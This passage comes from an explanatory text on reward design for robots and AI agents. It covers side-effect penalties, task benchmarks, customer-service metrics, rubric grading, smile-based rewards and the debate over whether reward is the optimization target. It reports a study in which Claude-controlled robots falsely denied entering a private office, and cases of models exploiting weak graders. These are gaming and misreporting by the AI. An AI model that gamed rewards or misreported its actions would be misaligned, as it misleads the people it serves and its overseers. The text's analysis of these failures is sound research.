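The repair hides damage to surrounding objects. If the robot knocks over a vase while opening the right drawer, the program stands the vase up again before Robometer scores the images. The reward therefore doesn't penalize the damage, and the designer has to add a separate penalty for it. The method also depends on a simulator. Policies trained this way worked on the real arm, but a robot that learns entirely in someone's kitchen has no simulated copy of the scene to reset.

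### What accuracy can predict

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. They measured it across copies of one model at different stages of training. An early copy makes errors of every kind, so its average error is a fair guide to how badly it will train a policy. They also measured only success, which rose in the drawer experiment too. Their result shows that a more accurate reward model tends to produce more successes, but it doesn't show what happens to a particular kind of failure.

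The model with the lower average error can be the more dangerous one. Suppose 100 attempts are scored from 1 to 5, and the correct score is 1 for the 14 that opened the wrong drawer and 5 for the rest. One model gives all 100 attempts a 5, so its average error is 14 × 4 / 100 = 0.56. Another gives every success a 4 and every failure a 2, so its average error is 1. Despite its larger error, the second model scores every failure below every success, while the first rewards opening the wrong drawer as much as opening the right one.

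In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B, which did well on average accuracy, gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for all attempts was 0.79. *CriticHack* recommends training reward models on examples in which the robot does the right action to the wrong object. Lee and colleagues had already trained their reward model on videos with swapped instructions, including near misses, so the examples may have to match the scene more closely than theirs did.

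A developer can therefore use average accuracy to reject poor reward models, then test the rest on failures of the policy about to be trained. Training can still produce new failures, like the flipped brick, so someone has to keep checking what the robot did without relying on the reward model.

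## Rewards for household robots and customer-service agents

A household robot works among many objects that its instructions don't mention, and a customer-service agent works for someone who may leave without saying whether the problem is solved. In both jobs, a designer can measure whether the task was completed much more easily than whether the owner or customer got the service they wanted.

### Paying for a clean floor

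The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), has an earlier version of the robot that tips out dirt to collect it again. Its robot brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. The later chapter *Intelligent Agents* recommends rewarding a clean floor instead, with one point for each clean square at each time step.

Suppose the floor has two dirty squares and the robot has 1,000 steps. If the robot gets one point for each load of dirt it collects, a robot that cleans both squares and stops earns 2 points, while one that keeps tipping out a load and collecting it again earns about 500. If the robot instead gets one point per clean square at each step, the first robot earns almost 2,000 points and the second about 1,500, because one of its squares is dirty half the time.

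Clean squares make a better reward than collected dirt, but they are harder to measure. A scale in the dustbag can weigh dirt, while counting clean squares requires a view of the whole floor. Russell and Norvig also note that average cleanliness doesn't show how cleanliness varies over time. A robot that always does a mediocre job can score the same as one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks.

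The reward also leaves out the rest of the home. The robot gets no penalty for knocking over a vase on the way to a dirty corner, and it may even gain reward by throwing away papers the owner left on the floor. The textbook suggests a penalty for noise, but a fixed penalty is the same at noon as when a child is asleep in the next room. A designer could add terms for the vase, the papers and the child, but would then have to do the same for everything else in the house.

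### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to avoid that list with one general penalty for disturbing the environment. At each step the robot receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how far the actual state departs from that baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. A robot should spend an extra second or two walking around a vase if the alternative is breaking it, because the penalty is larger than the value of the time saved. If asked for an omelette, it should still break the eggs, since the reward for making the omelette exceeds the penalty.

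Their measure of departure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of options:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. (Another version gives values in between when x takes many steps to reach.)

Suppose a room has a vase that is whole or broken, papers that are intact or shredded, and a floor that is clean or dirty, which makes eight possible states. Nobody can mend the vase or the papers, but the floor can change either way. All eight states are reachable from the original room. Breaking the vase makes four of them unreachable, so d is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking the vase and shredding the papers makes six unreachable, so d is 6/8, or 0.75. Cleaning the floor makes none unreachable, so d is 0. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can still restore the baseline, gives 1 in both cases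 of damage, so a robot that had already broken the vase would get no further penalty for shredding the papers.

The choice of baseline can create new problems. If the baseline is the room's starting state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, a robot removed sushi from a conveyor belt that was carrying it to a hungry customer, so that nobody could eat it. If the baseline is instead the room as it would be had the robot never acted, the robot has a reason to undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the robot.

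Krakovna and colleagues avoided both results by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then following the consequences of each choice. This version still fails when doing nothing is disastrous. In their example, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty doesn't discourage spilling it.

The method is also hard to use outside a grid world. Computing the measure exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, and a room described by 50 yes-or-no facts has over a quadrillion states. The formula also counts all states equally, so shredding a tax return gets the same penalty as shredding a flyer. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, but then people would have to say what matters in the home, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.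 Waking the sleeping child would also bring little penalty, because the child will eventually fall asleep again.

### Chores as logical conditions

Another approach is to specify how the room should be when the task is done. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced a language that expresses each goal as a logical combination of conditions such as *ontop*, *stained* and *cooked*. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) extended the idea to 1,000 everyday activities. Members of the public wrote the starting and goal conditions for each activity, in a form that doesn't require programming experience.

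A simplified goal for putting away three mugs might be:

- for every mug, *ontop*(mug, shelf) and not *stained*(mug)
- not *stained*(table)

This makes seven conditions, two for each mug and one for the table. The robot may wash the mugs in any order and carry them in any way, so the goal is consistent with the advice to reward outcomes rather than methods.

The benchmark's *Q-score* gives partial credit. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, it is the fraction of sub-goals completed, and where a goal allows alternatives, the score uses the one that fits best. If the robot washes all three mugs and puts two on the shelf but leaves the table stained, it has met five of the seven conditions and scores about 0.71, though it has not completed the chore.

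Robots have improved quickly on the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the official results of the benchmark's annual competition, which runs in simulation.

| | 2025 winner | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 50 | 100 |
| Time allowed, relative to the average human | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Average Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| Chores fully completed | 12.4% | 48.2% |

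He and colleagues came second in 2026, with 41.2% fully completed. When they counted the best result on each test case across many versions of their system, the figure was 79.5%. Such a system can therefore complete most of the chores, but no single version does so reliably. Another team controlled the robot with GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI. It completed 37% of the chores in one attempt at each and took more than 400 minutes per chore on average, including preparation.

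Partial credit can hide large differences between chores. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports the same average partial-credit score, a Q-score of 0.700, for spraying fruit trees and tidying a bathroom. But the robot finished spraying the trees in seven of ten attempts and tidying the bathroom in only two of ten. An owner would probably notice the difference in completion rates more than the equal scores.

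A condition on the final state also can't specify how the robot should reach that state. If a robot cuts raw chicken and then salad on the same board, and washes the board last, the kitchen looks the same as if the robot had washed the board in between. *PAIR* (2026), which tests household robots in homes with connected appliances, therefore includes the order of steps in its goals. It also gives no credit for a condition that was already true when the robot received its instruction, with one small exception. Without this rule, a robot could earn part of the score by standing still.

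### Finished, but with damage

The mug goal has no condition about the vase, so a robot that breaks it can still score 1. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measured how often robots finish a task while damaging something. They added a health value to every object in two household simulators, starting at 100 and falling with excessive force, heat, cold or spilled liquid. For force, the damage at each step is

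damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

An egg has a low threshold and a high Λ, so a small excess of force does a lot of damage.

They then ran GR00T, a general robot policy from Nvidia, without training it further on these tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Light a wood fire | 60% | 0% |
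| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

These are five of the eight tasks in the test. The last of the five has the lowest completion rate but the highest rate of completion without damage.

Balaji and colleagues also used the damage as a penalty, subtracting w × damage from the task reward. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate completed the task safely in over 80% of attempts, compared with almost none when the reward covered only the task. The penalty raised the rate of safe completion from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box. This approach is narrower than Krakovna's, and it works in a realistic simulator. However, someone has to set thresholds for each object by hand, and the damage measure misses harms such as dropping the owner's papers into the recycling bin.

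On a real robot, damage has to be detected from images. *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can do this. Its examples include "unsafe successes", such as an object that slips from the gripper but lands in the right place. On 249 recordings of a trained policy, one model labelled every attempt safe and was 67% accurate, because two-thirds of the attempts were safe. The best model, trained on similar examples, reached 75%. Even this figure is inflated, because Kim and colleagues centred the images for each unsafe attempt on the moment it became unsafe.

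A robot that talks to its owner can do a chore and then misreport what happened. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to control simulated robots in situations designed to expose failures. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100. The models were nearly always honest and safe when they answered written questions about the same situations. A reward based only on where objects in the house end up would not penalize the false denials.

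### Scoring a conversation by the database

A customer-service agent acts mostly by changing records, and a computer can compare records exactly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used this to score agents for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following a hidden script. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and changes orders, and has to follow the company's written rules. At the end, the reward is

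r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows either the return or the exchange, but not both. The customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The only change to the database should be the return of the bottle, refunded to the customer's credit card, and the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that makes the right refund but mentions only one amount scores 0.

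The program can compare everything in a shop's database, unlike in a room. If the agent also cancels another order by mistake, the databases differ and the reward is 0, even though nobody wrote a rule about that order. The agent can't raise its score by describing its work well.

The drawback is that each task must have exactly one correct outcome. If the script doesn't say which card the customer prefers, an agent can do everything right and still fail because the final database doesn't match the expected one. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times with an early agent, checked all the tasks that it rarely or never solved, and rewrote unclear scripts. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) relaxes the requirement. For a trip, it accepts any final state with one valid outbound ticket, one valid return ticket and one suitable hotel stay within budget. But when many outcomes are acceptable,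 the designer needs separate tests for unwanted changes. The AppWorld benchmark, which *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares with τ-bench, includes such tests.

Even a perfect database check leaves much of the service unscored. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still leave the database correct. Tone doesn't affect the reward, and neither do most false statements, because the program only searches the messages for the required text. In the water-bottle task, an agent could swap the two amounts, misleading the customer about both options, and still pass the text check because the messages would contain both amounts.

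The largest gap concerns customers who give up. When a request breaks the company's rules and no permitted alternative suits the customer, the database should stay unchanged. An agent that explains the rule and one that stalls until the customer leaves would both pass. An agent that never does anything would also pass, unless the task requires particular information in the reply. A designer can measure this weakness by scoring an agent that does nothing, as driving researchers do with planners that can't see the traffic.

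Yao and colleagues also measured reliability, since a company handles the same request thousands of times. Their measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate for one task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 0.54. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Current models are much stronger, and these figures are useful mainly as an illustration of the measure.

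Later benchmarks keep the same design and add harder situations. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains agents by reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated customers. It describes the successor τ²-bench, which adds technical support for telephones, where the customer also has to carry out some of the steps. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service. All these benchmarks rely on a known goal for each conversation, but real customers have no script or annotated correct outcome.

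### Resolution rates, handling times and surveys

Companies therefore use measures they can collect from every conversation. Common ones are the *resolution rate* (the share of cases closed without help from a human), average *handling time*, and average score in a satisfaction survey.

Suppose a company changes its software agent to make it harder for customers to reach a person. The table shows results for 100 customers before and after the change. A case counts as resolved if the customer stops replying, and only customers who get a solution or reach a person receive the survey.

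| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solves the problem | 70 | 60 |
| Customer reaches a person | 20 | 5 |
| Customer gives up | 10 | 35 |
| **Resolution rate** | 80% | 95% |
| **Average handling time** | 9.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| **Average survey score (1 to 5)** | 4.2 | 4.4 |

All three measures improve, although the number of customers who give up more than triples. The resolution rate rises because giving up counts as a solution. The handling time falls because a customer who gives up takes 4 minutes, one whose problem the agent solves takes 8, and one who reaches a person takes 15. The survey score rises because customers who waited for a person give a 3 and the others give 4.5, and fewer customers now wait. A weighted sum of the three measures wouldn't help, because the change would improve it under any positive weights.

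The company could count customers who come back with the same problem within a week, or call a sample of those who stopped replying. These measures are more expensive and slower, so an agent may train on thousands of conversations before the results arrive. A later section covers other ways a policy can go wrong when it is trained directly on customers' ratings.

Economists have studied the same problem with human workers. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can pay a bonus only for what it can measure. A bonus for one task makes the worker do more of it, and less of the others if they compete for the same time or attention. Their best-known example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and may then neglect to encourage curiosity and creative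 thinking.

For one measured and one unmeasured task, and a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

b = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one unit of unmeasured work, and k is how many units of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. (The full formula also lowers the bonus if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.) Suppose closing one more case is worth $4, and a worker cuts ten minutes of careful explanation to do it. If each minute is worth 30 cents, the best bonus is $4 − 10 × $0.30 = $1 per case. At 50 cents a minute, the formula gives −$1, so a plain salary is better than any bonus for closing cases.

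A salary works in Holmström and Milgrom's model because they assume that people do some of each task without a bonus. The comparison with software is imperfect, because a newly initialised policy does nothing useful without a reward. But a language model already has useful behaviour from earlier training, including some careful explanation. Combining a weak reward for closing cases with a penalty for moving far from that behaviour, like the penalty Laidlaw and colleagues tested, might have the same effect as the salary.

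Holmström and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks that are easy to measure from tasks that are not. A company could train one agent on address changes and give it a strong reward, because a database check covers almost everything that matters in that task. It could leave complaints to people, or to an agent whose training depends less on the number of cases closed.

### Checklists as rewards

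Many developers score the reply itself with a *rubric*, a checklist that another language model applies to each reply. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the positive criteria the reply meets and the negative ones it avoids, divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all criteria.

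A rubric for replying to a complaint might give 1 point for an apology, 3 for stating the refund, 2 for the date the money will arrive, and 4 for promising nothing the rules forbid. The score is the points earned divided by the 10 available. A reply that apologises, states the refund and makes no forbidden promise, but leaves out the date, scores (1 + 3 + 4)/10 = 0.8. An empty reply scores 0.4 because it makes no forbidden promise.

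Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model on medical and scientific questions with such rubrics and distinguished two ways the reward can fail. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models from different companies judged the same answers for comparison.

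To detect whether the grader was being fooled, they ran a check every 25 training steps. They took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit since the last check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

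The weak grader's scores kept rising even as the model trained with it got worse on a separate medical test, where it reached its best result at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger models trained with the weak grader exploited it in the same way. Both graders made similar kinds of errors. They often gave full credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, or inferred a statement that the answer never made. In the complaint example, a grader might accept "your refund is on its way" as stating both the amount and the date.

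A stronger grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the original medical model and the one trained using the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but got worse by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways it can mislead or ramble. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false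 ones.

This evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, used a panel of language models, and did not test whether a different balance of criteria would prevent the decline. They also didn't study customer service, though a rubric for complaints could easily have the same imbalance. An agent trained on such a rubric would learn to add apologies, disclaimers and policy details to every reply, and a customer who wanted a refund would have to search the reply for the amount.

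One remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out some criteria at random during training so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a grader so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them. Dropping criteria at random can't add one that nobody wrote, so a company that trains on a rubric also needs judgements made without it. It can show reviewers an old and a new reply to the same complaint, without the rubric, and ask which one they would rather have received.

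## Smiles, ratings and engagement as rewards

When reviewers choose which of two replies they would rather have received, they can consider things no rubric lists. A designer could therefore skip listing outcomes and reward the machine whenever people react well to it, for example by smiling, giving a thumbs-up or staying to see more. The reaction should reflect everything the person noticed and cares about, but it leaves out whatever they didn't notice, and a policy may learn to produce the reaction without doing the person any good.

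### A machine rewarded for human happiness

The most ambitious version of this idea is in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), which aims to make machines safe even when they are far more intelligent than people. Rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are always ambiguous, so Hibbard proposed giving the machines emotions to guide their learning. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned recognition into a more intelligent machine as its reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as reward.

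Hibbard foresaw that a machine maximising average happiness could raise that average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people score 7 and a tenth scores 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 7 if the tenth person dies. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) suggested giving dead people the lowest possible score. If that score is 0, the death lowers the average to 6.3.

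The email was part of an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, who had used the 2001 proposal in a draft book chapter as an example of how a reward can fail. A neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might give a tiny drawing of a smiley face the same label as a smiling person. A machine rewarded for smiles, and powerful enough to rearrange matter, could then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

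In an earlier email in the exchange, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why training might not reveal the fault. Early in its development, the machine can't make such objects, so nobody can label them "not a smile". Once it can, the reward from a vast number of smiley faces far outweighs the reward lost when a few programmers frown.

Hibbard replied that the scenario seemed inconsistent, because a machine able to take over the galaxy would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a drawing would not fool it.

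In a further email, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that being able to tell two things apart doesn't determine how to classify them. Any program can tell that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels. But whether a picture counts as a smile depends on what the person who labelled the examples had in mind, which the pixels don't contain. Suppose the training examples are three smiling people, labelled positive, and some dogs, cats and boats, labelled negative. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both classify every example correctly. They differ only on things like smiley faces, which aren't among the examples. The learning method determines which rule the machine learns, and a larger computer with the same examples could still learn the wrong one.

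Hibbard answered that people agree about most classifications, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. By then Hibbard had also given up fixing the recogniser in advance. In a revised design from 2004, one learning process keeps updating how it classifies who is human and who is happy, and is rewarded when people agree with it. A second process learns how to act and is rewarded for the happiness that the first one recognises. Yudkowsky thought the problem remained in the first process, which might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

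The revision helps as long as people can see the machine's mistakes and correct them, because each correction adds a missing example. It stops helping if the machine acts faster than people can label examples, or if it can influence what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky's point about classification also holds for much weaker systems, such as the robots that earned high rewards without doing the task when GPT-5 estimated their progress.

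### Forced smiles

Even a perfect smile recogniser would leave a second problem, because people can smile without being happy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which paralyses their facial muscles into constant smiles. He calls this a *perverse instantiation*, meaning that the AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the programmers' intentions.

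Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that this definition covers too much. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they hadn't thought of. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Its programmers didn't intend that move, but nobody calls it perverse. Wolf-Brenner also doubts that an AI violates its programmers' intentions if they never stated them. A person who makes a ham sandwich for a guest without knowing that the guest is a vegetarian has done nothing wrong.

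The criticism of the word "intention" is fair, but a designer can describe the difference without it. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was what its programmers wanted, so a surprising way to win was still a success. A smile is a proxy for happiness, and paralysing the facial muscles produces a smile without making anyone happy. Whether the cook was to blame doesn't change what the vegetarian was served.

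Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues against the whole family of scenarios. Loosemore argues that they assume a machine that stores its goal as an explicit statement, reasons logically about how to achieve it, picks the plan with the highest expected score, and never doubts its conclusions. A superintelligent machine, in Loosemore's view, would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers told it that a plan to drug everyone into happiness was a mistake, it ought to take their protest as evidence of an error. Loosemore contrasts the assumed design with one in which a great many weak constraints together determine what the system does, as they seem to in the human brain, so that no single faulty statement could have so much influence.

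Loosemore is right that the scenarios depend on the design. Present-day language models don't work by logical deduction from one goal statement, and they use a great deal of context to interpret instructions. A model asked in words to make people smile is unlikely to suggest paralysis. But a separate program computes a reward, and training adjusts the system to increase that reward, whether or not the system could work out what the designer meant. Doubting its own reasoning wouldn't help the system much either. It could check every fact about forced smiles, including the fact that its designers would hate them, and forced smiles would still earn the maximum reward.

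### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

Both sides of the argument about smiley faces assumed that a machine trained with a reward will try to obtain it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this usually doesn't follow. In common training methods, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations, which Turner describes as a process that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". This can happen even if the agent has no representation of the reward.

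Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and moving its arm towards the bin. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it could seize the button and press it, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change the robot so that it no longer put rubbish away.

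Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a policy that pursues clean floors does as well as one that pursues reward. Evolution similarly selected for having many descendants, but most people don't make that their main aim.

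The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. It concerns methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, without a model for planning ahead. Some older algorithms that keep a table of values for every situation are proven to find the best policy eventually, but only under conditions a real robot can't meet, such as trying every action. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, notes that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A planner that uses a smile recogniser to score thousands of possible plans, then carries out the one with the highest score, is designed to aim at high scores.

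Turner has also applied the argument to a trainer who presses the button whenever the machine makes them smile. Turner would expect the machine to learn many habits tied to particular situations, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby, rather than a single desire for smiles. Other researchers replied that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that one simple goal plus a general ability to plan may be more compact than many habits. Nobody in the exchange could show which is more compact in a real network.

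Turner has since become less confident on one point. The robot in the example had no internal representations of reward for training to strengthen, but a language model may have them, because it is trained on text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins.

This dispute matters a great deal for predictions that a machine will seize control of its own reward, but less for choosing a reward today. The bicycle that rode in circles had no concept of reward and circled because circling had been rewarded. A policy trained on smiles could likewise learn to flatter people. Two of the original objections to Hibbard therefore hold for almost any design. A recogniser's examples don't determine how it will label unfamiliar cases, and a real smile can occur without happiness. Filling a galaxy with smiley faces would also require an enormously powerful machine that plans for the highest score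 and that nobody can correct.

### Training on facial reactions

Some researchers have trained systems on facial reactions, at a much smaller scale. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used these reactions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things like cats and crabs.

They first tested whether facial expressions carry any information about quality. Seven people rated 30 sketches in total while a webcam recorded their expressions. Higher ratings went with more contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and with less concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). Contentment therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

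Next, Jaques and colleagues showed 28 people 334 sketches by Sketch RNN, which draws each one from a list of 128 numbers. They trained one network to predict people's expressions from the numbers, and a second to change the numbers so that the predicted expressions became more positive. They had fewer than 70 examples for each kind of object.

They then compared the old and new sketches in two blind tests. In the first, with 76 people, the new sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness. Changes in contentment and concentration were in the intended direction but too small to be sure of. In the second, 79 people choosing between pairs of sketches preferred the new ones 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times, or 62% to 38%. The second test is more convincing because viewers judged quality directly, whereas the first measured the same expressions that the training had optimised.

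The study also shows that a smile can be an unreliable reward. One viewer smiled broadly at a scribble, and people smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces on the webcam. Viewers also showed more sadness and less concentration as they saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session. After training, the network drew cats with larger, smiling faces. These may be better drawings, or people may tend to smile back at a smiling face.

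People also smile when frustrated. Researchers at MIT found that frustrated smiles appear faster than smiles of delight, so a system could in principle distinguish them by timing. Jaques and colleagues averaged the strength of each expression over the whole viewing, which discards the timing.

### Reactions as evidence about the reward

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded people's reactions to events whose value was already known, then trained a network to predict the value from the reaction. This meant they did not have to assume that a smile means approval.

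The first task was a simple game in which a bus moves around a grid. The bus earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, and loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people each watched three rounds. Their payment depended on the bus's score, so they had a reason to want it to do well. The researchers told them only that the study was recording their reactions, so that they wouldn't try to teach the bus by making faces.

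Reading the reactions was hard even for people. Six of the researchers watched recordings of the participants' faces beside a version of the game with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the objects from most to least valuable. Their rankings correlated with the true order at 0.21 on average, where guessing gives 0. The best reached 0.57, and one did worse than guessing. The trained network also did significantly better than guessing on rounds held out of its training, using facial movements, nods and head shakes from before and after each event.

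Cui and colleagues then let the bus learn from ten new people in real time. In nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a bus moving at random, which is a low bar. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to values that lead to the best behaviour. Each session was only one round.

How the bus used the reactions matters more than the scores. It kept a probability for each possible ordering of the three objects, updated these probabilities after each reaction, and acted on the most likely ordering, rather than earning reward for smiles. Suppose there are only two possibilities, that passengers are good or that they are bad, and the bus starts by giving each a probability of 50%. If people smile after a pick-up 60% of the time when passengers are good and 30% of the time when they are bad, one smile raises the probability that passengers are good to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%.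 A second smile raises it to 80%.

A bus like this gains nothing by forcing people to smile, because its score depends on passengers and parked cars, and a forced smile would mislead it about the value of either. This answers Bostrom's example well, but it works because the designers listed the possible goals in advance, and three objects have only six orderings. If the list for a household robot left out the owner's privacy, no reaction could teach the robot to respect it.

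The network also worked to some extent on a different task. Fourteen of the participants watched a robot arm sort objects. The arm earned 2 points for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost 1 for putting in anything else. When Cui and colleagues combined everyone's reactions, the resulting ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking. But the participants had nothing else to look at and were paid according to the result, whereas the owner of a household robot may be smiling at something unrelated, such as a phone.

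### Smile and politeness scores for staff

Employers have started to use similar technology on people, and news reports have sometimes made it sound more intrusive than the evidence supports. In July 2024 the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon introduced a smile-scoring device in about 240 shops. Lu reported in *Japan supermarket chain uses AI to gauge staff smiles, speech tones* that the system would "assess and standardise" employees' smiles and had renewed a debate about workplace harassment. Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully* described it as a training tool, but also said that it scores clerks as they greet customers.

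The most detailed account of the device is an article on IoTBiz, a Japanese trade site. Employees greet a terminal, typically when they arrive for work, and it scores their smile out of 100 and gives feedback on the volume, clarity and pitch of their voice. They earn points and unlock harder levels by practicing. The device therefore seems to score practice greetings rather than service to customers, but it keeps a record for each employee, which managers can use to compare shops and praise high scorers.

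Aeon first tried the device in eight shops with about 3,400 employees. Undercover visitors found that staff smiled at and greeted customers about 1.6 times as often as before. The account includes no comparison with shops that didn't have the device, so some of the increase may have had other causes. The visitors counted smiles and greetings, which the device trains staff to produce, and the account has no information on whether customers were more satisfied.

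Reports about Burger King conflict in a similar way. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* wrote that a voice assistant in employees' headsets listens to every drive-through conversation and gives each a politeness score. An Associated Press report, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026), confirmed with the company that it was testing the headsets in 500 American restaurants. The company denied that the purpose was to score individuals and called the system a coaching tool, but both sides agree that it listens for particular words, such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and passes the results to managers.

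None of this is reinforcement learning, but a company could easily use the same counts as rewards to train software that takes orders. The software would learn to say "please" more often, but it would get no reward for noticing that a customer had ordered the wrong meal.

### Clicks, viewing time and comments

Few products track their users' facial expressions, but most online services record what users click on, how long they stay, and what they like, share or comment on. This behavior is usually called *engagement*. A service that ranks posts by predicted engagement is using engagement as a reward, even if it doesn't train with reinforcement learning.

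YouTube's recommendations once relied largely on clicks, and the company later moved to watch time. The invented figures below show why watch time was an improvement but still not enough. Each column describes a video shown to 100 people.

| | Misleading title | Useful lesson | Long quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
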